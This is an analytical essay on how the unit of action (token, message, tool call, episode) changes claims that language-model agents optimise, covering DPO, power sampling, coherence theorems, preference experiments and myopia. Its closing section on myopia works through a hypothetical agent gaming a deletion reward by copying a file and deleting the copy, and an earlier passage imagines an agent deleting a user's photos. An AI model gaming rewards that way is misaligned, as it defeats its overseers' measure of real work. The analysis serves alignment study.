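E over o of [max over a of value(a, o)] ≥ max over a of [E over o of value(a, o)]

There is no such observation within a message, so the two sides are equal. A message that contains both calls falls on the right-hand side.

Sutton, Precup and Singh proved in 1999 that stopping an option early never lowers the expected return if the agent does so only when choosing again has a higher value than continuing. The theorem assumes that the agent otherwise keeps the same policy over options. The expected return is strictly higher from any state in which the agent has some chance of reaching such an interruption.

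The proof resembles the one for ordinary policy improvement. Interrupting once and then following the old policy is better by assumption, and the same reasoning applies to each later interruption. In the disk example, one option is "check the newer backup, then delete the 2021 one". If the check fails, continuing has a value of −10, while stopping and deleting the downloads instead has a value of 0.6. Allowing the interruption raises the expected value of starting this option from −1.2 to 0.92.

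The theorem assumes that the agent knows both values exactly and can stop without penalty. An agent with poor estimates may abandon a good plan because of a small error. The theorem is compatible with the result of Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, whose agents completed more household tasks after training with a small penalty for switching subgoals early, because that result concerns what a network learns, while the theorem compares two agents whose values are already known.

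An agent loses value only when its action commits it to the same later commands whatever the results are. An episode policy is the largest of the five units, but it contains a response to every possible result of the check, so the best one also has an expected value of 0.92. If the agent knows the probabilities and remembers everything, choosing the best complete policy in advance gives the same expected return as choosing the best action at each step.

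The formula for π∗ also fails when applied to a whole episode that includes outside information. It raises the probability of every high-reward transcript, but a transcript contains tool results, which the agent cannot control, as well as the model's own text.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to make either of two tool calls. The safe call always gives exp(r/β) = 2.5. The risky call gives 1 or 5 with equal probability, and the outside world determines which. The whole-transcript formula treats the tool's result as part of the text that the agent chooses, so it gives the risky call an average factor of 3 and a probability of 3/5.5, or 55%. But the agent can't choose the result, so the correct calculation averages the rewards before taking the exponential. This gives the risky call a factor of √5, about 2.24, and a probability of 47%.

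This matters for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of responses that people have ranked. DPO relies on the following relation for each individual text:

β log(π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − V(x)

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that their token-level derivation could extend DPO to conversations with several turns, but each step in that derivation only appends a token. Xie and colleagues restrict their results to problems in which everything after the prompt is deterministic. They believe DPO's objective is unsuitable for random environments without further changes, because the relation it relies on no longer holds for each transcript. A user's replies and a tool's results are random from the model's point of view, so the results of Xie and colleagues don't cover most agents.

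### Choosing one token at a time

The best choice can also differ between single tokens and a whole message, if the program chooses each token without regard to what may follow. Suppose a model starts its text with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. There are four equally likely endings after A, and two after B, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy decoding (sampling at temperature zero) starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.6 · 0.25 = 0.15. The most probable text starts with B and has probability 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36.

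Lowering the temperature is a milder version of greedy decoding. It raises each next-token probability to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The temperature is 1/α, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities. One can also raise the probability of each complete text to the power α and rescale those. Researchers call the result the power distribution and describe the general operation as sharpening. In the example, squaring has these effects:

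| | Text starts with A | Text starts with B | Probability of the most probable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 40% | 36% |
| Squaring per token | 69% | 31% | 30% |
| Squaring per text | 41% | 59% | 59% |

Squaring per token makes the most probable text less likely than it was before, because it moves probability towards A at the first step. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call it a common misconception that the two procedures are the same, and prove that they differ. For the first token a, the two rules are

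per token: P(a) ∝ p(a)^α

per text: P(a) ∝ p(a)^α · [sum over continuations c of p(c|a)^α]

The sum in brackets is large when a few continuations have most of the probability and small when many share it. With α = 2, the sum is 4 · 0.25² = 0.25 after A and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 after B. Multiplying these by 0.6² and 0.4² gives 0.09 for A and 0.131 for B, which normalise to 41% and 59%.

This example is consistent with the equivalence between tokens and messages. Talwar and colleagues show that the power distribution is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective when a text's reward is β(α − 1) times its log-probability under the original model. A token-by-token policy reaches this optimum if it includes the sum over continuations, which acts as the soft value. Low-temperature sampling leaves out that sum, so it differs from the power distribution in choosing tokens without lookahead. A token-level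 description allows both.

Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require raising the probability of every possible text to the power α and adding up the results, so Karan and Du approximate it with Metropolis–Hastings, a statistical sampling procedure. The program extends the text by a block of up to 192 tokens, then repeatedly picks a random position, rewrites the text from there on, and accepts or rejects the new version. The chance of acceptance depends on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, each raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the program was to propose each version. After enough rounds, the accepted texts follow the power distribution. Karan and Du used about ten rounds per block, which took roughly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

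With whole-text sharpening at α = 4, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 74.8% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. It solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling and 69.0% at the corresponding low temperature, so low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained. A copy trained with reinforcement learning on similar problems solved 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the model solved 57.3% with sharpening and the trained copy solved 53.7%. Across three models and three tests with checkable answers, sharpening whole texts beat low temperature by 1.5 to 14.7 percentage points.

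Later work made the procedure faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with a token-by-token method that uses samples to estimate the sum over continuations. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial texts in parallel, occasionally copying the promising ones and dropping others. It reports matching or beating Karan and Du's procedure in 13 of 16 model-test combinations, at 7 to 40 times the speed.

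Talwar and colleagues doubt that any of these programs samples from the power distribution. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 texts in parallel, the effective number of different samples fell to about eight within 64 tokens, and the final texts had only six distinct beginnings. They compared it with a simpler program that writes 16 texts at a low temperature and, after every 64 tokens, keeps and copies the four most probable ones.

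They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution directly. This let them track how close each model came to the target during training. The percentages of MATH500 problems solved with α = 4 were:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power-SMC method | Keep the four most probable | Fine-tuned to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0 | 63.1 | 70.6 | 70.0 | collapsed |
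| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 38.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 43.6 |

The simple program did almost as well as Power-SMC on all three models, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from preferring probable texts. Matching the target more closely helped only the second model. That model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, also rose from 35.1% at low temperature to 41.0%. The evidence covers two tests and small models, so gains could be larger elsewhere.

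The optimum for this reward is not always a good answer. The first model collapsed to very short answers, because every additional token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a particular text of 10 tokens is about 13,000 times as probable as a particular text of 100 tokens, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power increases that ratio to about 3 · 10^16. Karan and Du's program didn't shorten its answers, which averaged 679 tokens on MATH500, compared with 600 for the original model. Talwar and colleagues argue that the faster samplers, too, avoid the collapse because they never get close to the target.

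The most probable text may not contain the most probable answer. Suppose the four texts that start with A are different calculations that all arrive at the answer 12, while the two that start with B arrive at 15. The original model answers 12 with probability 0.6, so a majority vote over many samples would almost certainly return 12. Squaring per text lowers the probability of 12 to 0.41, and the vote returns 15. If 12 is correct, sharpening has made the majority vote unreliable. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) studies this conflict between sharpening and methods that combine several samples, and changes the target distribution to preserve the variety those methods need.

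### Cut and summarised contexts

The equivalence also assumed the model sees all of the text so far. A long task can produce more text than the model accepts as input, so many harnesses delete old messages or replace them with a summary. The agent may then have to act without a record of its earlier actions, even though they still have effects.

Game theorists distinguish two ways of acting at random. A player with a mixed strategy draws one complete policy at random before the game and follows it throughout. A player with a behaviour strategy makes a separate random draw at each decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equivalent for a player who has perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did earlier. For every mixed strategy, there is a behaviour strategy that gives each outcome the same probability, whatever the other players do.

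A language model that samples its tokens follows a behaviour strategy. If its input contains the whole history, it can reproduce any random choice among complete episode policies. The chain rule is the special case with no outside input during the episode, where a random choice of a whole text becomes a series of random token choices, each depending on all the earlier tokens.

Without perfect recall, this can fail. Suppose an agent opens one of two network ports at random, so that an attacker can't predict which, and later has to connect to the same port after the harness has deleted the record of its choice. With a mixed strategy, the agent would pick one of two policies at random, "use port 1 throughout" or "use port 2 throughout". It would always connect, and the attacker would guess correctly only half the time.

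An agent that makes a separate draw at each step can connect reliably only by becoming predictable. If it opens port 1 with probability p and later tries port 1 with probability q, it connects with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is at most the larger of p and 1 − p, which is also the attacker's chance of guessing the port. A summary that records the port number would solve the problem.

Forgetting is more severe when the agent can't tell whether it has already faced the present decision. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein analysed this in 1997 with the story of an absent-minded driver, who has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home. The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. His payoff is 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he drives past both.

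Before he sets off, the driver can choose only a single probability p of driving on, because he has to treat both exits alike. His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always leaving gives 0 and never leaving gives 1, so the best policy involves chance. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't involve chance.

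Now suppose the driver follows this policy and comes to an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of trips, so he may assign a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 to being at the first. If he reconsiders p from this point on, his expected payoff is

0.6 · (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 · (4 − 3p)

which is highest at p = 1/3. He now wants to leave more often than he planned, although all he has learned is that he is at an exit, which he knew would happen. A driver who used p = 1/3 from the start would earn only 1 on average. The best policy and the apparently best choice at the exit have come apart.

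Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver's second calculation is mistaken, because at an exit he can decide only what to do there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he drives on now, his expected payoff is 0.6 · (2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 4) + 0.4 · 1 = 1.6. If he leaves, it is 0.6 · 0 + 0.4 · 4 = 1.6. The payoffs are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. On this view, the conflict comes from treating a change of policy at both exits as a single act at one of them.

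Even with this correction, an agent that chooses one act at a time can miss the best policy. Suppose it faces the same decision twice and cannot tell the occasions apart. It scores 1 if it picks A both times, 2 if it picks B both times, and 0 otherwise. If it expects to pick A on the other occasion, it does best to pick A now, so "always A" is stable. "Always B" scores twice as much, but to switch to it the agent would have to change its choice on both occasions.

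The same can happen to a language-model agent if its harness keeps only the latest message. When the agent receives the same input twice, the network computes the same next-token probabilities both times. Developers who retrain the network change its response both times, so they face the same problem as the driver when he plans before setting off. With the driver's payoffs, an agent at temperature zero would make the same choice each time and earn at most 1. Sampling with the right probabilities would raise its average payoff to 4/3. If the harness added a note that the agent had already continued once, the agent could earn 4.

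## Claims that a model optimises or maximises expected utility

In the examples so far, the reward was known and the problem was to find the best behaviour. People who call a language model an optimiser usually do the reverse, inferring from its behaviour a reward or utility function that it maximises. Such a function always exists if it may depend on every detail of the text, so the claim has no content until the person making it specifies the unit of action and the outcomes that have value.

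### A reward for every model

Rafailov and colleagues prove a lemma about the token-level decision process with a KL penalty. For a fixed reference model and a fixed β, every reward function over tokens has exactly one optimal soft Q-function, and every soft Q-function is optimal for exactly one reward function. The soft Q-function gives the value of adding token a to text s. It already includes the term β log π_ref(a|s), so the formula for the best policy becomes shorter:

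π∗(a|s) = exp[(Q∗(s, a) − V(s))/β]

A language model converts its raw scores for the tokens, called logits, into probabilities by the same formula when it samples at temperature β. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the logits of any language model are the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. One can calculate that reward by subtraction:

r(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − β log π_ref(a|s) − V(s + a)

where V is zero for a complete text. To show that no two rewards share a Q-function, they work backwards from the last tokens to the first place where two rewards differ. All later values are equal, so the Q-values at that place must differ. This step needs the fact that a text only grows and never returns to an earlier state.

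Suppose a model writes a single token, which is "delete" with probability 0.9 or "keep" with probability 0.1, while the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, the model is optimal if the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, for "delete" and log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61, for "keep". A model with the two probabilities swapped is optimal if the rewards are swapped too. Even an untrained network with random weights is optimal for the rewards that its probabilities imply.

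The lemma is therefore no evidence about a model's goals. The calculation derives the reward from the same probabilities that the reward is supposed to explain, so it would produce a matching reward for any behaviour. The probabilities also don't determine a unique reward. Adding the same constant to every logit after a given text leaves the probabilities unchanged, but moves some reward from the last token of that text to the next token.

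Even if a whole message counts as one action, the claim that a model maximises expected utility is uninformative when the reward can be chosen to fit the model. Any model π is optimal for the reward β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) if the objective includes a KL penalty of weight β for departing from a reference model π_ref. The claim becomes informative when somebody fixes the reward without looking at the model's probabilities. For example, if the reward is 1 when a program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, most models fall short of the optimum, and one can measure by how much.

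### A theorem that excludes some behaviour

Coherence arguments are attempts to derive a utility function from an agent's choices without assuming a particular reward. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, give a short version that shows which assumptions the result depends on. The environment is deterministic, so the current state and action determine the next state. The agent observes the whole state, and its policy gives one action for each state and time. Reward depends only on the state at a final time T.

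Under these assumptions, the value of an earlier state is the best final value that the agent can still reach from it:

V(S, t) = max over next states S′ of V(S′, t + 1)

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a next state with the highest V. A commenter on the theorem gives the example of a building with two prize rooms, A and B, where a visitor can reach either room from the front door or the side door. Suppose her policy is to go to A from the front door and to B from the side door. The first choice is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, and the second only if B is worth at least as much as A, so her policy can be optimal only if the rooms have equal value.

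Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference. If the rooms lead on to other places, the places where she ends up must also have equal value. These equalities can form a chain, so if X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z. Under the theorem, a policy whose chains connect all the final states is optimal only if every final state has the same value, in which case any behaviour would be optimal. An example is an agent that can reach every state at every step but always stays where it is. Any policy whose chains don't connect all the final states is optimal for some set of values that are not all equal.

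The absence of earlier rewards is essential, because any policy is optimal if one can choose a reward for each step, as with the token rewards above. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell reject the common objection that every system maximises some utility function. They say that coherence concerns "utility over some specific stuff", particularly things far from the agent's current decision. An agent that makes inconsistent choices about the distant future may still maximise something, but only something close to its current decision.

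The theorem covers policies that are only nearly optimal, because an inconsistent choice by such a policy implies that two values are close together. It doesn't cover an agent that is uncertain about the current state. Such an agent may have reasons to store information for later, and the proof no longer works.

### Whole texts as outcomes

The argument about the prize rooms fails if the state also records which door the visitor used. "Room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are then different outcomes, and she may value the first highly and the second not at all. In the discussion of the theorem, the commenter concludes that if states contain their own history, "paths will never merge", and someone replies that this looks correct. In the same thread, Steve Byrnes makes the related point that if the agent always starts in the same place and only one path leads to each final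 state, one can explain any path as the best way to reach its final state.

That discussion's conclusion applies fully to language models, although the discussion is not about them. In the token-level decision process, only one sequence of tokens leads from a prompt to a given text. Two texts of the same length that differ anywhere can never lead to the same final text, because adding tokens cannot remove the difference. The same choice between two texts therefore never arises in two different states, so there are no inconsistent preferences to find.

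The theorem therefore excludes no deterministic policy when outcomes are whole texts. Any such policy is optimal if all texts are padded with blanks to the same length and each complete text scores one point for every token that the model would have chosen at that place, given the tokens before it. From any unfinished text, the model then gets all the remaining points by following its policy. If the model always writes A, for example, the two-token text AA scores 2, AB and BA score 1, and BB scores 0.

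These values depend only on final states, as the theorem requires, but they explain nothing. This is still largely true when the model samples its tokens. A model that gives every token nonzero probability maximises plain reward only if all texts have the same value. With the KL penalty, however, any model is optimal for some message-level reward, and that reward can serve as the value of each complete text.

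One has to group texts by their meaning or effect to get a claim that could be false. Suppose the agent in the disk example can write either "The newer backup makes this one redundant" or "The 2021 backup is out of date" before its last command. After either sentence, it can delete the 2021 backup or the old downloads. Suppose it deletes the backup after the first sentence and the downloads after the second.

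Whether the agent's choices can both be optimal depends on how outcomes are grouped. If outcomes are texts, both choices can be optimal. If outcomes are the files left on the disk, the agent has faced the same two outcomes twice and chosen differently, so it can be optimal only if it values them equally. If only the amount of free space matters, and both deletions free 30 gigabytes, both choices lead to the same outcome and are consistent.

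Taking tool calls as the unit doesn't settle which histories count as the same outcome. A list of all calls and their results only grows, and deleting file 1 and then file 2 gives a different list from deleting them in the opposite order, although the disk ends up the same. If the unit is the episode policy, there is only one choice for each prompt, so contradictory choices can show up only across prompts that lead to the same outcomes.

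### Disputes about coherence arguments

Richard Ngo (2019) raised the same problem for agents in general in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. In his example, a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. This looks irrational if the outcomes are cities, but if they are complete histories of the world, she may prefer histories in which she makes a round trip. Ngo adds that she never quite returns to her starting state, since she is older and remembers the journey.

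An observer can call her incoherent only by sorting outcomes by the features that people care about. Ngo notes that no theorem requires an agent to sort them that way. Some reasonable goals depend on the history, such as writing a book that somebody reads in each of the next thousand years. He has since added a note that he is no longer confident his two definitions are useful, though he still broadly agrees with the argument.

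Byrnes regards the possibility that each final state has a unique history as mostly a technicality. If each does, a preference never to tell a lie could in theory be a preference about the exact positions of molecules in 2050. In practice, many histories lead to endpoints that no one can tell apart by measurement. He gives the example of a ledger that records history but can be altered later, so that different histories can end in the same entry. He makes an exception for a ledger that nobody can alter, and says that an agent that cares about such a ledger really has preferences about histories.

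The context of a language-model agent is often a ledger of this kind, because the model can add to it but can't erase anything. So the case Byrnes treats as an exception is normal at the token level. But a harness that replaces old messages with a summary can give two different histories the same text, and the theorem can then apply to texts as well.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues for the weaker conclusion that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. By this she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a force is compatible with Ngo's point that a utility function for some description of the world always exists. But it still requires outcomes to be grouped, because otherwise there are no inconsistencies for it to remove.

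Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* disputes a different step. The argument usually begins with the claim that, according to certain theorems, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own preferences. Thornley replies that the theorems people cite don't show this. For instance, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but the theorem is not about bad strategies.

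One of the axioms, completeness, requires that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley thinks an agent can instead have what he calls a preferential gap. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with an extra dollar. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, she would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album.

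A gap can lead to a loss. Suppose she trades the egg and the dollar for the album, and then trades the album for the egg alone. Neither trade goes against her preferences, but together they cost her a dollar. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she knows the trades in advance and her strict preferences are transitive, she can always follow this rule without acting against a preference.

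A commenter replies that Thornley would need a more convincing case against completeness and would have to address other possible ways of showing that agents with incomplete preferences lose out. One can also object that an agent with complete preferences avoids the loss without remembering its earlier options or foreseeing later ones. Thornley's point still holds against this second objection, because he aims to show that advanced agents needn't have complete preferences, and the rule is one way for them to manage without them.

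The dispute depends partly on the unit of action. Each exchange is acceptable as a separate choice, and the loss appears only when the two count as one course of action. The rule is also a property of an episode policy, because what it permits depends on what the agent turned down before. A language-model agent could follow the rule within one context that lists the earlier offers, but not across separate prompts.

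### The most probable answer and the best action

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Simon Goldstein argues that language models are bound to make incoherent choices because of how they produce text. An agent that maximises expected utility compares actions by how good their results are likely to be. A language model asked to choose between two actions outputs the description that is more probable after the prompt, or draws one at random according to its probability. Goldstein argues that choosing by the probability of the text can't reliably imitate choosing by expected utility.

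Suppose a model is uncertain which order of preference among A, B and C should guide its answer. It gives these probabilities to the possible orders:

| Order of preference | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 0.4 |
| B, then C, then A | 0.2 |
| C, then A, then B | 0.2 |
| C, then B, then A | 0.2 |

When asked to choose between A and B, the model answers A with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It also chooses B over C and C over A with probability 0.6 each. At temperature zero, it therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader can exploit this cycle with a money pump. The model starts with C, pays a little to swap it for B, pays again to swap B for A, and pays a third time to swap A for C, so it ends up with C again but has lost three payments.

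If the model samples each of the three answers independently, they form a cycle in one direction with probability 0.6³ and in the other with probability 0.4³, or 28% in total. Sampling can produce cycles even when the most probable answers are consistent.

Goldstein gives a similar argument for bets. Suppose a model considers three hypotheses about two events, A and B, that can't both happen:

| Hypothesis | Probability of the hypothesis | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
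|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

At temperature zero, the model outputs a probability of 30% for A and 40% for B, because the first hypothesis is the most probable. But it outputs 30% for "A or B", because the other two hypotheses both give that figure. If it buys separate $100 bets on A and B at these prices and sells one on "A or B", it pays $70 and receives $30. The winnings cancel out whatever happens, so it always loses $40. A person who averaged over the hypotheses would say 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent.

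The argument assumes what Goldstein calls semantic coherence, which means that a model's answers to different questions reflect one underlying set of probabilities assigned to the sentences' meanings. If the model answers "yes" to "Is A true?" with probability 0.4, it must answer "no" to "Is A not true?" with the same probability. The argument also assumes that the model remains uncertain about preferences and chances, and that each question comes in a separate prompt.

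A model could escape by giving up semantic coherence. It could answer the questions about A and B and about B and C as usual, then force its answer about A and C to fit. Goldstein objects that such a model would be worse at predicting text, because in this example people choose C over A 60% of the time. A model could also escape by becoming certain of one answer to each question. He thinks training discourages this too, since intermediate probabilities predict varied text better and developers add terms that penalise extreme ones.

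Goldstein accepts a third way out. If all the questions come in one conversation, the model has its earlier answers as input and can make the later ones consistent with them. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. The agent of the model would be a single agent behind all conversations, and he argues that its choices are bound to be incoherent. The agent of the context exists only within one conversation and may be coherent. In another conversation, the same network may give different first answers and act on different preferences.

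Whether the cycle appears depends partly on what counts as one choice. It appears when each answer to a fresh prompt counts as a choice by the same agent, but can disappear when the choice is a policy for a whole conversation, which may include the rule "keep to your earlier answers". Goldstein suggests that people could one day use money pumps to take resources from AI systems that had turned against humanity, and that short conversations might therefore be safer. But an agent that spends hours on a task normally has its earlier trades in its context, so anyone exploiting it would also need a way to erase them.

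Goldstein regards fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, as irrelevant because a fine-tuned model still outputs text according to its next-token probabilities. That is true, but reinforcement learning affects his assumption that the model stays uncertain. He bases that assumption on text prediction, and reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for matching the variety in a body of text.

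If the probabilities in the example come from the reference model and the rewards satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C), training to the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the odds of A against C by exp[(u(A) − u(C))/β]. The reference odds are 0.4 to 0.6, so the most probable answer changes from C to A once the difference in reward exceeds β log 1.5, or about 0.41β. The cycle then disappears at temperature zero. With a difference of 3β, the model chooses A about 93% of the time, so occasional cycles remain under sampling.

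However, reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee coherence. If the three options earn the same reward, the best policy keeps the reference model's probabilities, and so keeps the cycle. Real training also covers only some of the choices that a model might face. The argument is thus a reason to expect some incoherence across separate prompts, but it doesn't prove that trained agents can't be coherent. Experiments are needed to find out how often cycles occur.

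### Utilities from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' stated choices fit a single utility function by asking which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs. They found that more capable models made more coherent choices, and concluded that capable models appear to form coherent value systems that developers did not explicitly program.

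The usual analysis gives each outcome a number u and assumes that the probability of choosing X over Y depends only on the difference:

P(X over Y) = 1/(1 + exp[u(Y) − u(X)])

This is the Bradley–Terry model. If u(X) is 3 higher than u(Y), it predicts that the language model chooses X about 95% of the time. It can't reproduce Goldstein's cycle, because X can be the more probable choice only if it has the higher utility. If A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60% of the time, the best fit gives all three options the same utility and predicts 50% for each pair.

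Unlike the rewards that follow from Rafailov and colleagues' lemma, these utilities can fail to fit. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, and there are about 35 trillion ways to choose one outcome from each pair. Only about 3.6 million of these, or roughly one in ten million, match some ranking. The test is so strict because the investigators add a grouping that whole texts lack, by deciding in advance that "outcome X" is the same outcome in every question although the surrounding text differs.

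*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome (religion, animals, countries and policy). The researchers fitted utilities to some of the choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, ranging from 88.9% to 100% across the 28 combinations of model and outcome type. This is good evidence that each model's answers follow a stable ranking. It doesn't show what the ranking reflects, since a model that always picked the country whose name comes first in the alphabet would also score 100%.

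The unit of action in such tests is often a single letter. One prompt in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes two observations about the world, asks which implied state the model would prefer and tells it to respond with only "A" or "B". A second prompt lets the model reason first and give the letter at the end, so the action is a whole message, including the reasoning. The two prompts can give different utilities for the same network.

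A model can also favour a letter regardless of which option it labels. *Social Priors* (2026) takes the probabilities of the two letters directly from the model's first token, and presents every pair in both orders to account for this bias. For example, a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.7 in both orders favours the letter and has shown no preference between the options.

### From letters to longer behaviour

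A utility function fitted to a model's answers to two-option questions predicts its other answers to such questions, but it need not predict what the model does with tools. The model computes the probability of answering "B" from the question, and the probability of a file name from a long record of commands. Next-token prediction does not guarantee that the two will reflect the same preferences. For example, a model might consistently answer that it would rather keep a user's photographs than free a gigabyte, then delete the photographs during a clean-up because no step in the work presented that choice.

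*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, including Goldstein, 2026) brings the two closer together by making models carry out what they choose. The researchers tested 20 models from ten providers. In each trial, the model names one of two tasks on the first line of its response and then starts on that task. The researchers randomised the order of the options and separately estimated each model's bias towards the first or second option, which was large for several models.

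In one experiment, models chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger for more capable models. The evidence for the trend with capability is moderate, because without the Gemini models the correlation is 0.49 (p = 0.05) and the rank correlation is 0.40 (p = 0.11).

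Another experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Each model received 720 pairs of tasks from different sectors of the economy. Professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest, and real estate ranked lowest. The models agreed less about these tasks than about which questions they preferred to answer. Rank correlations between pairs of models were around 0.5 to 0.6 for the tasks, compared with a median of 0.79 for the questions.

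Wang and colleagues also found that preferences among three randomly chosen options formed cycles less often in more capable models. This is evidence against treating the incoherence Goldstein describes as fixed, since the models answered separate prompts at temperature 1, where he expects the most incoherence. The result is still compatible with his claim, which is only that models can never be perfectly coherent in this way.

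Because the model has to perform the task, its choice is more than a hypothetical answer, but the measured choice is still the first line of a message. In the GDPval experiment, the researchers cut off each response after 300 tokens to save money, without telling the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model works harder on tasks it prefers or uses its tools to avoid the others.

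In one experiment, what models wrote freely helped to predict what they chose. Researchers let models write about anything they liked, then constructed questions whose answers would resemble those texts. Nearly every model ranked these questions highest when they were compared with real ones from Quora. However, both the free writing and the choices were text, and neither involved tools.

Tests of other kinds of behaviour give mixed results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* then uses its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports what it calls a "utility-behavior gap". Wang and colleagues cite a similar result from Zhou and Ackerman (2026), who tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance on tasks and found no reliable effect.

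*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard one-off preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to its partner's payoff, to effects on the environment and to inequality. Every model's estimated weight on the environment was high in the questions and much lower in the games. The weight on the partner's payoff was also lower in the games, and the weight on inequality was close to zero in both settings. A utility function estimated from the questions would therefore mispredict the models' choices in the games.

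A model with stable preferences could still show a gap of this sort. In a game, a good move also depends on what the other player will do, so a model may choose badly because it misjudges that player. The researchers therefore model preferences and imperfect decision-making together. Any estimate of an agent's preferences depends on assumptions about what it knows and how well it reasons, and longer tasks leave more room for error in both.

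*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a result that points the other way. When models worked on an agentic task that led to a donation, their persistence depended on who would receive the money. Persistence is a property of a whole run, so this result is closer to evidence about conduct than any choice between two lettered options.

None of these experiments fits utilities to a model's answer letters and then uses them to predict an agent's tool calls. Such a test would need an environment where different sequences of calls lead to the outcomes that appeared in the questions, and tasks easy enough that a failure to reach the preferred outcome couldn't simply be a lack of skill. If the utilities predicted which outcomes the agent brought about, even when the wording and order of the calls changed, the claim that it maximises them would have support from more than its choice of letters.

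## Myopia depends on the length of the step

A description of what an agent maximises must also specify how much of the future counts. An agent is myopic if it chooses without considering anything after the current decision step. Some safety researchers would like AI systems to be myopic, because a system that ignores the future has no reason to behave well now in order to misbehave later. Whether a language model is myopic, and whether that would make it safe, depends on how long a step is.

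### From one token to many episodes

An agent is myopic per token, per message or per episode if it ignores everything after the current token, message or episode. An agent that also gives weight to later episodes is non-myopic across episodes.

Suppose the agent in the disk example earns one point for every gigabyte it deletes. It can cheat by copying a one-gigabyte file and then deleting the copy. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on the step:

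| Type of agent | What it ignores | When the trick pays |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic per token | The rest of the message and everything later | Never, because copying earns nothing by itself |
| Myopic per message | Later messages and their effects | When one message contains both commands |
| Myopic per episode | Later runs | When both commands fall in the same run |
| Non-myopic across episodes | Nothing | Even when it copies the file this week and deletes it next week |

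The second agent would never send a message that only copies a file, but it has a reason to write a script that copies the file and deletes the copy. It writes the tokens of the copy command, which earn no reward, because of the delete command that follows. It is therefore myopic over messages and far-sighted over tokens. In general, an agent that is myopic over one step is far-sighted over every shorter step inside it. When an agent that is myopic over messages chooses token t of an n-token message, it gives full weight to a reward k tokens later if t + k ≤ n and no weight otherwise.

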